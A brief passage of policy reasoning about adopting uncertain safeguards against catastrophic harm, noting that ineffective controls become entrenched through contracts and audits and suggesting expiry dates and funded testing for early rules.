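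A control that protects against catastrophic harm could be worth adopting even with a much lower chance of working than other controls would need. But the decision should take into account that a control that turns out to be useless can be hard to remove once contracts and audits refer to it. A regulator that has to act early can reduce this problem by giving the rule an expiry date and funding a test of the control at the same time.
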